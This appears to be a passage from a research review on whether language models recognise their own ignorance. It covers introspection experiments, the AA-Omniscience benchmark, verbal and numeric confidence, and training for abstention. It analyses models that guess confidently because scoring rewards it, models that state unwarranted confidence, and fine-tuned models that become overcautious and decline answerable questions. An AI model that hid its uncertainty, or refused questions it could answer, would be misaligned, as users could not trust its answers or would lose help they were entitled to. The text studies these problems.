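To test for privileged access, the researchers trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama 70B's behaviour as Llama had received. Llama predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no descriptions of the new behaviour. The model's predictions about itself still matched what it did.

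Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its own reply, such as whether a number is odd, by simulating itself. It would work out the reply internally and then read off the property. This is an advantage over an outside observer, but predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it is right. A model could correctly predict that it would give 3 July as Kalai's birthday without detecting that it had made the date up. Self-prediction could still help with calibration, because Nakkiran and colleagues theorise that a model becomes calibrated by anticipating how its answers will be distributed.

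The ability was also narrow. The models could not reliably predict properties of long replies, such as stories, and the training did not improve their performance on related tests of self-awareness. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reported no privileged access in a similar experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave, and each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. These models were much smaller than Llama 70B and the task was different, so the two results can both be correct.

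### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Binder's comparison has a problem because Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design. Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does because GPT-4o processes the questions differently, even if Llama has no special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by including nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting values.

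They chose grammar because it allows a direct measurement of what a model has learned. Given a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they calculated:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A positive value means the model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, using eight prompts, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model can introspect, its replies should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences more closely than they match those assigned by a very similar model.

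The study covered 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. It began with 1,048 pairs of sentences but tested introspection only on the 294 pairs where the results varied enough to be informative. The models usually identified the correct sentence by either method, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only about 0.25.

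Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's direct preferences. But a model's replies did not match its own preferences any better than similarity alone would predict. They also found no evidence of privileged access in a second experiment, on word prediction.

This is the best control for similarity among these studies, and it weakens but does not refute Binder and colleagues' case. Song and colleagues used only prompts, and Binder and colleagues had also found that models predict themselves poorly unless trained to do so. The result may also not extend from grammar to factual knowledge. Competent models all learn much the same grammar but vary more in the facts they know, so a model may have little private information to report about grammar.

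### Acting on a sense of confidence

A model might have a signal of its own confidence that it can use but not describe. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Ackerman therefore studied models' choices instead of their self-descriptions. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it over. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong. In the Second Chance Game, a model must predict its own answer and adjust its response accordingly.

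Most of the models showed some sign of using an internal confidence signal in the Delegate Game. Their choices were related to their earlier uncertainty or accuracy on the same questions, even after Ackerman controlled for the questions' surface features. Several models also did well enough in the Second Chance Game to suggest that they could anticipate their own answers without special training. But Ackerman describes both abilities as quite limited and dependent on context.

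The Delegate Game is closer to everyday use than the grammar test, because handing over a question resembles deciding to search the web. But how strongly it supports privileged access depends on how well the controls captured difficulty, because a model could also choose sensibly by handing over every question that any model would find hard.

In their AwarenessBench test, Li and colleagues ask models directly whether they know how to solve a problem. They ask this in a separate conversation from the one in which the model answers, so it must judge the problem without seeing its own reasoning. The test has 453 exam questions, 15 of which the researchers also gave to 36 people. On those 15 questions, they compared the yes-or-no judgements of 18 models from 2024 and 2025 with the models' actual results. The two matched between 29% of the time, for Claude 3 Haiku, and 63%, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

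Twelve of the 18 models scored below 50%, the match rate expected from tossing a coin. Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2%, which would fit a model that guessed every exam answer and always said it could solve the problem. On such hard questions, scores below 50% probably mean that models often said they could solve problems they got wrong.

The researchers also report that the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness. This figure is weak evidence of how well people or models judge their own knowledge, because people's scores combined the 15 exam questions with a test of recognising their own writing. The researchers gave everyone 100% on that test because the three people in a pilot had made no mistakes. AwarenessBench also has no comparison with another model's predictions, so even a high score would not have shown privileged access.

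### Does a separate circuit count as self-knowledge?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely put the state into words. For example, a model strongly inclined to write "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with that word without having recognised anything about itself.

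Lindsey tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Someone who saw only the conversation could not have known which concept Lindsey had added, so these successes seem to involve privileged access. But they were unreliable and involved an artificial change to the activations, so they don't show that a model can check whether it remembers someone's birthday.

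A model could also judge its knowledge without introspection in this sense. Suppose one circuit recalls facts about a name and a separate circuit estimates how familiar the name is. Both develop from the same training text, so names that appear often will usually have many stored facts and a strong familiarity signal. The familiarity circuit can then be right most of the time about whether the model knows facts about a name, without reading the recall circuit's activations. The circuit that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar names may work like this.

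Whether this counts as recognising one's limits depends on what the judgement is for. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs a warning that is usually right, and a separate familiarity circuit can provide one. The circuit's signal also differs from a pure estimate of difficulty, because it reflects the text this particular model was trained on. But the circuit does not detect whether the model knows the fact, so it fails when a name is familiar and the fact is missing, as when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper.

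To separate these possibilities, researchers could teach a model one obscure person's birthday, then ask whether it knows that person's birthday and birthplace, and the birthdays of several equally obscure people. If the model were only estimating how hard such questions are in general, it would give the same answer about every birthday. If it were relying on a circuit that detects familiar names, it might say it knows the birthday it was taught, but it would also say it knows the person's birthplace, which the training never mentioned. Its answer would change for the birthday alone only if the signal were tied to the stored fact.

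## How well do models say that they do not know?

Even if a model's activations encode that it lacks an answer, the user benefits only if the reply reflects this. The model can decline to answer, or it can answer and state its confidence as a percentage or with a word such as "probably". Researchers test these two responses in different ways.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The main test of whether models decline to answer when they do not know is AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025. It penalises wrong answers, whereas on most tests a model loses nothing by guessing, because declining earns no credit either.

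*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The answers are short and exact. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partly right, 28.0 as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as declining.

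The models cannot search the web. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Few people add such instructions to everyday questions, so models may guess more often in ordinary use than in these tests.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The test also produces two other figures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

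hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer does not change it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, but TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* points out that this does not mean 91% of all its answers were false.

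### Knowing more and guessing less

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable answered 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

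Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. Its accuracy was at most about 66%, and may have been much lower. If it had been higher, Carbon's net score would have been in the top three, which were all versions of Fable 5.2. The table shows the results that 1,000 questions would produce for Fable, for Carbon at two possible levels of accuracy, and for a model that always declines to answer.

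| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% accurate | 650 | 14 | 336 | 4% | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 30% accurate | 300 | 28 | 672 | 4% | 27 |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance are therefore separate abilities. Fable was better at knowing the answer, and Carbon was better at admitting ignorance. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. If a wrong answer did one and a half times as much harm as a right answer did good, Carbon would score higher at 65% accuracy. At 30% accuracy, Carbon would score higher only if a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as a right answer did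 good.

Earlier results also showed that a more accurate model can have a higher hallucination rate. At the launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose strongly with model size but the hallucination rate did not follow it.

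Fable's scores may partly reflect another model's answers, because Anthropic's "fallback" system can pass questions that raise safety concerns to that model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across a wider set of tests, mostly on scientific questions. Fable 5.2 also ran with a fallback.

### Why a low rate can mislead

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible, and a net score of 0. At the launch, that net score would have put it fourth out of 36 models. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

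Some very small models now have extremely low rates. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1% on the original questions in August and September 2026, and LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% on the current version. Models of this size can't store many specialist facts. Even if MiniCPM5-1B matched Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy of 16%, it must have declined or only partly answered about 83% of the questions. It was probably less accurate than that and declined more.

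A model can achieve a low rate without recognising which answers it does not know. Suppose it declines 900 of 1,000 questions at random and gets 10 of the other 100 right. Of the 990 questions it does not get right, it answers 90 wrongly, a rate of 9%, close to LFM3's. The problem would be visible in its net score of −8, which is negative because the model gives far more wrong answers than right ones.

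A model also improves its rate when it declines questions it could have answered correctly. A model with 500 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 200 refusals has a rate of 60%, because it answered wrongly on 300 of the 500 questions it did not get right. If it also declined half the questions it had got right, its rate would fall to 40%, although it would still give 300 wrong answers. Researchers could check whether a model declines the right questions by making it answer the ones it declined and counting how many it gets right.

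### How the scores have changed

*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones at its launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. By April 2026 the top score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 43 in August, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44.

The table compares four models on the original version of the test. For all but Claude 4.1 Opus, the hallucination rate is calculated from the accuracy and net score.

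| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Fable 5 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus because it knew more. But when it didn't give the right answer, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong one instead of saying that it did not know. Fable 5.1 knew slightly more than Fable 5 but had the same net score because it also guessed more.

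Each model fails on a different set of questions, so a rising rate does not prove that newer models are worse at recognising their ignorance. A larger share of the questions that a strong model gets wrong may have a tempting false answer or a mistake in the official answer.

Google's models improved differently, mainly by giving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with an accuracy of 53% and a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33 with an accuracy of no more than 56%. At least 17 of the 20 points gained must therefore have come from the drop in wrong answers, and the newer model's hallucination rate must have been about 55% or lower.

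These figures are not directly comparable with the current ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 43 for Fable 5.1 to 67 for Fable 5.2, but the 24-point difference does not measure the size of the improvement.

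### Confidence as a percentage

A model that answers a question can also state how likely it is to be right. It writes this percentage token by token, like any other text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the number depends on the question, any reasoning and the answer already written. The number need not match the token probabilities or the activations. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a stated percentage as one noisy measurement of confidence.

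Evidence on the quality of these measurements is mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* describes earlier work in which asking chatbots for a percentage could give better results than using their token probabilities. This is plausible because post-training can distort those probabilities. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found modern reasoning models' stated confidence to be well calibrated, although older studies had questioned whether stated confidence was reliable.

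Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* compared stated percentages with token probabilities as measures of confidence in seven models answering multiple-choice knowledge questions. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated percentages and 0.43 for token probabilities, both very poor. Stated percentages were also worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, in both English and the African languages. On a second test, in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the difference in calibration was small.

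A high percentage may show only that the model has settled on an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence depended more on how strongly a model had settled on an answer than on whether the answer was correct. This held for ordinary chat models and reasoning models, including on expert-level questions and when models answered in their own words. In the earlier example, Gemma strongly preferred "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58. If its stated confidence followed that preference, it would be high, and the user would have no warning of the error. Other researchers attribute overconfidence partly to models taking too little account of the answer they have just written. Both problems could exist, in different models or on different questions.

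Even well-calibrated percentages do not prevent errors if the model still answers when its confidence is low.

### Confidence in words

People usually express doubt in words rather than percentages. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested how faithfully the wording of 16 models reflects their internal confidence, using ten datasets that included factual questions, science and maths.

The researchers split each reply into separate claims. One example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two. To estimate the model's confidence in a claim, they sampled 20 more replies and measured how many supported it. A second language model rated how certain the wording sounded, from 0 to 1. They then calculated:

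faithfulness = 1 − average gap between wording and confidence

Suppose that all 20 replies agree that Obama is a politician and 12 agree that he was born in 1961. The model's confidence is 1 in the first claim and 0.6 in the second. If the wording of the two claims scores 1 and 0.4, the gaps are 0 and 0.2. The average gap is 0.1, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.9.

Liu and colleagues' overall score gave equal weight to every level of confidence, from very unsure to certain. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often used no hedges, even when their answers varied widely.

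With the best simple prompt for each model and dataset, telling the models to express uncertainty raised these averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the prompt mattered little. The gain is limited evidence that the models matched their wording to their confidence, because a model that gave every answer in the same half-certain tone would score 0.75. In most of the models, the certainty of the wording was only weakly correlated with confidence, so they may have hedged more without focusing on the answers they were less confident in.

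Liu and colleagues did better with prompts that told a model to reflect on its own confidence and include it in the answer. These raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time. Some methods designed to make confidence match accuracy lowered faithfulness. One of them, which has the model state relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence, reduced GPT-4o Mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.21 on one set of factual questions.

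Hedging wrong replies can make people less likely to accept them. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to every wrong AI reply and to no right ones. People then accepted 34% of the wrong replies, compared with 59% without hedges. They accepted 74% of the right replies, not significantly different from 79% before.

In practice, hedges have to be placed without knowing which replies are wrong. When the researchers placed them according to the system's own uncertainty, some wrong replies carried no hedge, and people accepted 62% of those, up from 56%. The increase is small and may be due to chance, but it points to a possible drawback of hedging. Readers who see hedges on some replies may assume that the replies without them are reliable.

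### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to notice and express doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models express doubt faithfully on maths, science, law and other difficult subjects. They scored how certain each step of the written reasoning sounded, then compared the scores with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. One estimate used activations and token probabilities, another used token probabilities alone, and the third sampled the same step ten more times to see whether the model would repeat it.

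The clearest comparison was of two chat models with versions of them that other researchers had trained to reason, using two million worked solutions in maths and science from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The table shows results on graduate-level questions, with the first estimate of internal confidence.

| Model | Certainty of wording | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
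| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After training, both models hesitated, questioned and corrected themselves more often, but their internal confidence did not fall. They may have copied the hesitant style of DeepSeek-R1's solutions without connecting it to their own uncertainty. These faithfulness scores are not comparable with those in *MetaFaith*, because Gani and colleagues averaged over only the range of confidence that each model showed.

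Less faithful wording is not always worse for the user. Two other reasoning models in the study got 40% and 47% of the same graduate-level questions right. If the retrained models did about as well, their doubtful wording was closer to their real accuracy than their internal confidence was. However, a model's wording can also change too little as questions get harder. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 87% of competition maths problems right but only 11% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Between the two sets, the certainty of its wording fell only from 0.75 to 0.55.

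How faithful a model appears also depends on how its internal confidence is measured. Across whole pieces of reasoning, the certainty of the wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which estimate is the model's "real" confidence. Prompts that had made ordinary chat models more faithful barely improved the faithfulness of reasoning models on any of the three confidence measures, although they did make the answers more accurate.

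Longer reasoning does not seem to make models much more willing to decline to answer. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 79% as its reasoning effort went from high to the maximum. Its calculated hallucination rate was about 57% at both settings and 59% at the one in between, a difference small enough to be due to rounding. All three settings involve a lot of reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how the model would do without any.

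Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, which leaves fewer questions on which a model needs to say that it does not know. But on the remaining questions, a model may express doubt in its reasoning and then leave it out of the final answer, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with some of the models they tested.

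## Does training teach models to guess, and can it teach them to abstain?

Even the leading models answer many questions they should decline, perhaps partly because of how developers train them. In pre-training, a model learns to produce probable text, so it learns to put a date where a date belongs, whether or not it has stored the right one. Post-training could correct this, but it often rewards a lucky guess and gives no credit for "I don't know".

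### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must make errors at a certain rate even if its training text contains no false statements. Their proof covers arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover statements such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

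The proof relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Their share of the sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once, for example, should expect to keep finding new ones.

Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times. Einstein's appears many times, but 20 million of the statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is then 20%. In more text from the same sources, about 20% of the birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

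A base model imitates its sources, so about 20% of the birthdays it gives will also be for such people. Nothing in its training favours one date over another, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these birthdays will be false. The model will therefore be wrong on almost 20% of birthdays overall.

Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

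error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 8%, because chance has a larger effect in a smaller sample.

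Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not remove the problem of guessing. Those replies reflect what their writers did not know, so a model that imitates them will decline about as often as the writers did, regardless of what it knows itself.

Calibration usually compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, but in this argument it compares how often the model writes particular statements with how often they occur in its sources. The model in the example could also be well calibrated in the usual sense. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it gives each one about 0.3%, which is the chance that the date is right. The error occurs because the program picks a date anyway. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model has no signal of its ignorance, and Kalai and Vempala consider it compatible with research showing that models can detect their own hallucinations.

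### Writing an answer is harder than judging one

Kalai and colleagues derived their result by comparing two tasks. In one, the model writes a statement. In the other, it sorts an equal mix of true and false statements. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. The researchers proved that the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, minus small corrections.

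A model that has never seen someone's birthday can tell true claims about it from false ones no better than chance. It gets half of them wrong, so its error rate when it states the birthday itself is close to 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so its error rates are low both when it judges spelling and when it writes.

The comparison also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" over ten attempts. It processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes counting them hard. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

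### Assumptions and objections

The original proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, which favours the model, since errors in real training text would only add to its mistakes. It also assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. Finally, it assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true, which fits birthdays well but many other subjects badly.

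Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to this last assumption because it would make scientific discovery almost impossible. A chemist can tell that some untested formulas are more promising than others, and a model may be able to as well. If each promising candidate has a 10% chance of being right, a model that proposes them will make one discovery for every nine false claims. The researchers trained models on materials science and gene regulation, varying the share of one-off facts in the training data. Models trained on more one-off facts made more correct predictions about results that became known only after their training data ended. Some of the guessing that produces false birthdays can therefore be useful in science if someone checks the guesses.

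Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that being badly calibrated is not enough for a model to avoid hallucinating. Under similar assumptions, a model that writes statements absent from its training text will very probably write false ones too, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone does not prevent this.

The singleton rate also fails to explain some well-known hallucinations. Models often invent books and articles, yet most real publications appear many times in the training text, on authors' web pages and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that too little memory can force a model to make errors even on facts it saw in training.

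Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models that choose each item in a list based on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, such as an actor, a director and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows an error rate below the singleton rate when a model is miscalibrated, and these models became less well calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

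They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, in some cases only 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without making the models less accurate, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations, which included larger language models. Repetition makes a model favour facts it has learned well, so it less often generates claims it has not learned. A model can therefore make fewer errors without being any better at recognising what it does not know.

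None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Pre-training does not produce such a program because its output would be a poor imitation of ordinary text.

### Why guessing pays

Developers could teach a model to decline during post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

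In a review of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, but under its grading guide, declining to answer may still score lower than a fair reply with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The figures come from the follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

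| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, which scored 20.2%.

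The last two rows also suggest that GPT-5-mini declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give. The instruction may also have changed some of its other answers, but the gap is large enough to support this interpretation.

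The incentive argument is convincing about what these tests reward, but it does not show how much the tests have shaped any particular model. Developers choose their own training rewards, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowered its accuracy. Three of the four researchers who made the argument work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may be inclined to give more weight to public tests than to developers' choices.

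### How large should the penalty be?

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right then expects:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

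| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is too low for a question about a lift's weight limit and may be too high for a pub quiz.

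Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the confidence threshold in each question of established tests, instead of creating more tests for hallucination. The model only has to answer when its confidence is above the threshold and decline when it is below, without reporting a percentage. Researchers can check whether it does this by repeating the test with several thresholds.

### What happens when models know the penalty

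In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores.

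| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

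The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used the check to choose the better of its two answers. Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models received no extra training, so they already had some ability to adjust how often they declined.

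That ability was limited. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. They answered too often even though they had been given the rule.

The wording of the instruction can also greatly affect how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to decline multiple-choice questions when their confidence was below a given threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 other prompts, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

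Most users do not state a threshold. A model that declines only when a question states the penalty would still invent birthdays in ordinary conversations, so developers also need to train models to decline by default.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

Early methods used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In R-Tuning (2023), researchers had a model answer a set of questions, then trained it to add that it was sure after the answers it had got right and unsure after the others. Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled several answers to each question and trained the model to decline the questions it did not answer reliably. In both cases, the training examples depended on what that particular model knew.

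Both methods taught models to decline many new questions they could not answer, and the effect of R-Tuning extended to other kinds of task. The main drawback was that models also declined questions they could have answered. Cheng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning made their model too cautious, and that training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced the problem. Llama also became too cautious in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues.

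Wrong labels may account for some of this. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer can be missing from a test's list of accepted answers. If researchers mark such an answer wrong and train the model on the result, they teach it to decline a question it can answer. The cut-off matters too, because researchers have to label each question as known or unknown, and a question the model gets right six times out of ten is not clearly either.

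### Rewarding abstention and honest percentages

Reinforcement learning lets developers directly set the penalty for a wrong answer. In a common form, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, which favours guessing, as an ordinary test does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards for declining to answer substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

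If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns 0.3, a model does better to decline when its confidence is below 30%. Too high a reward for declining would make it decline questions it could probably answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces occasionally. This may be why fine-tuning the model on examples of declining before reinforcement learning sometimes helped it decline more of the questions it should.

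Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer together with a percentage, and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.40 if it states 100%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.49 if it states 70%. The best policy is to state the true probability p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the average reward is highest when the model also chooses the answer most likely to be right.

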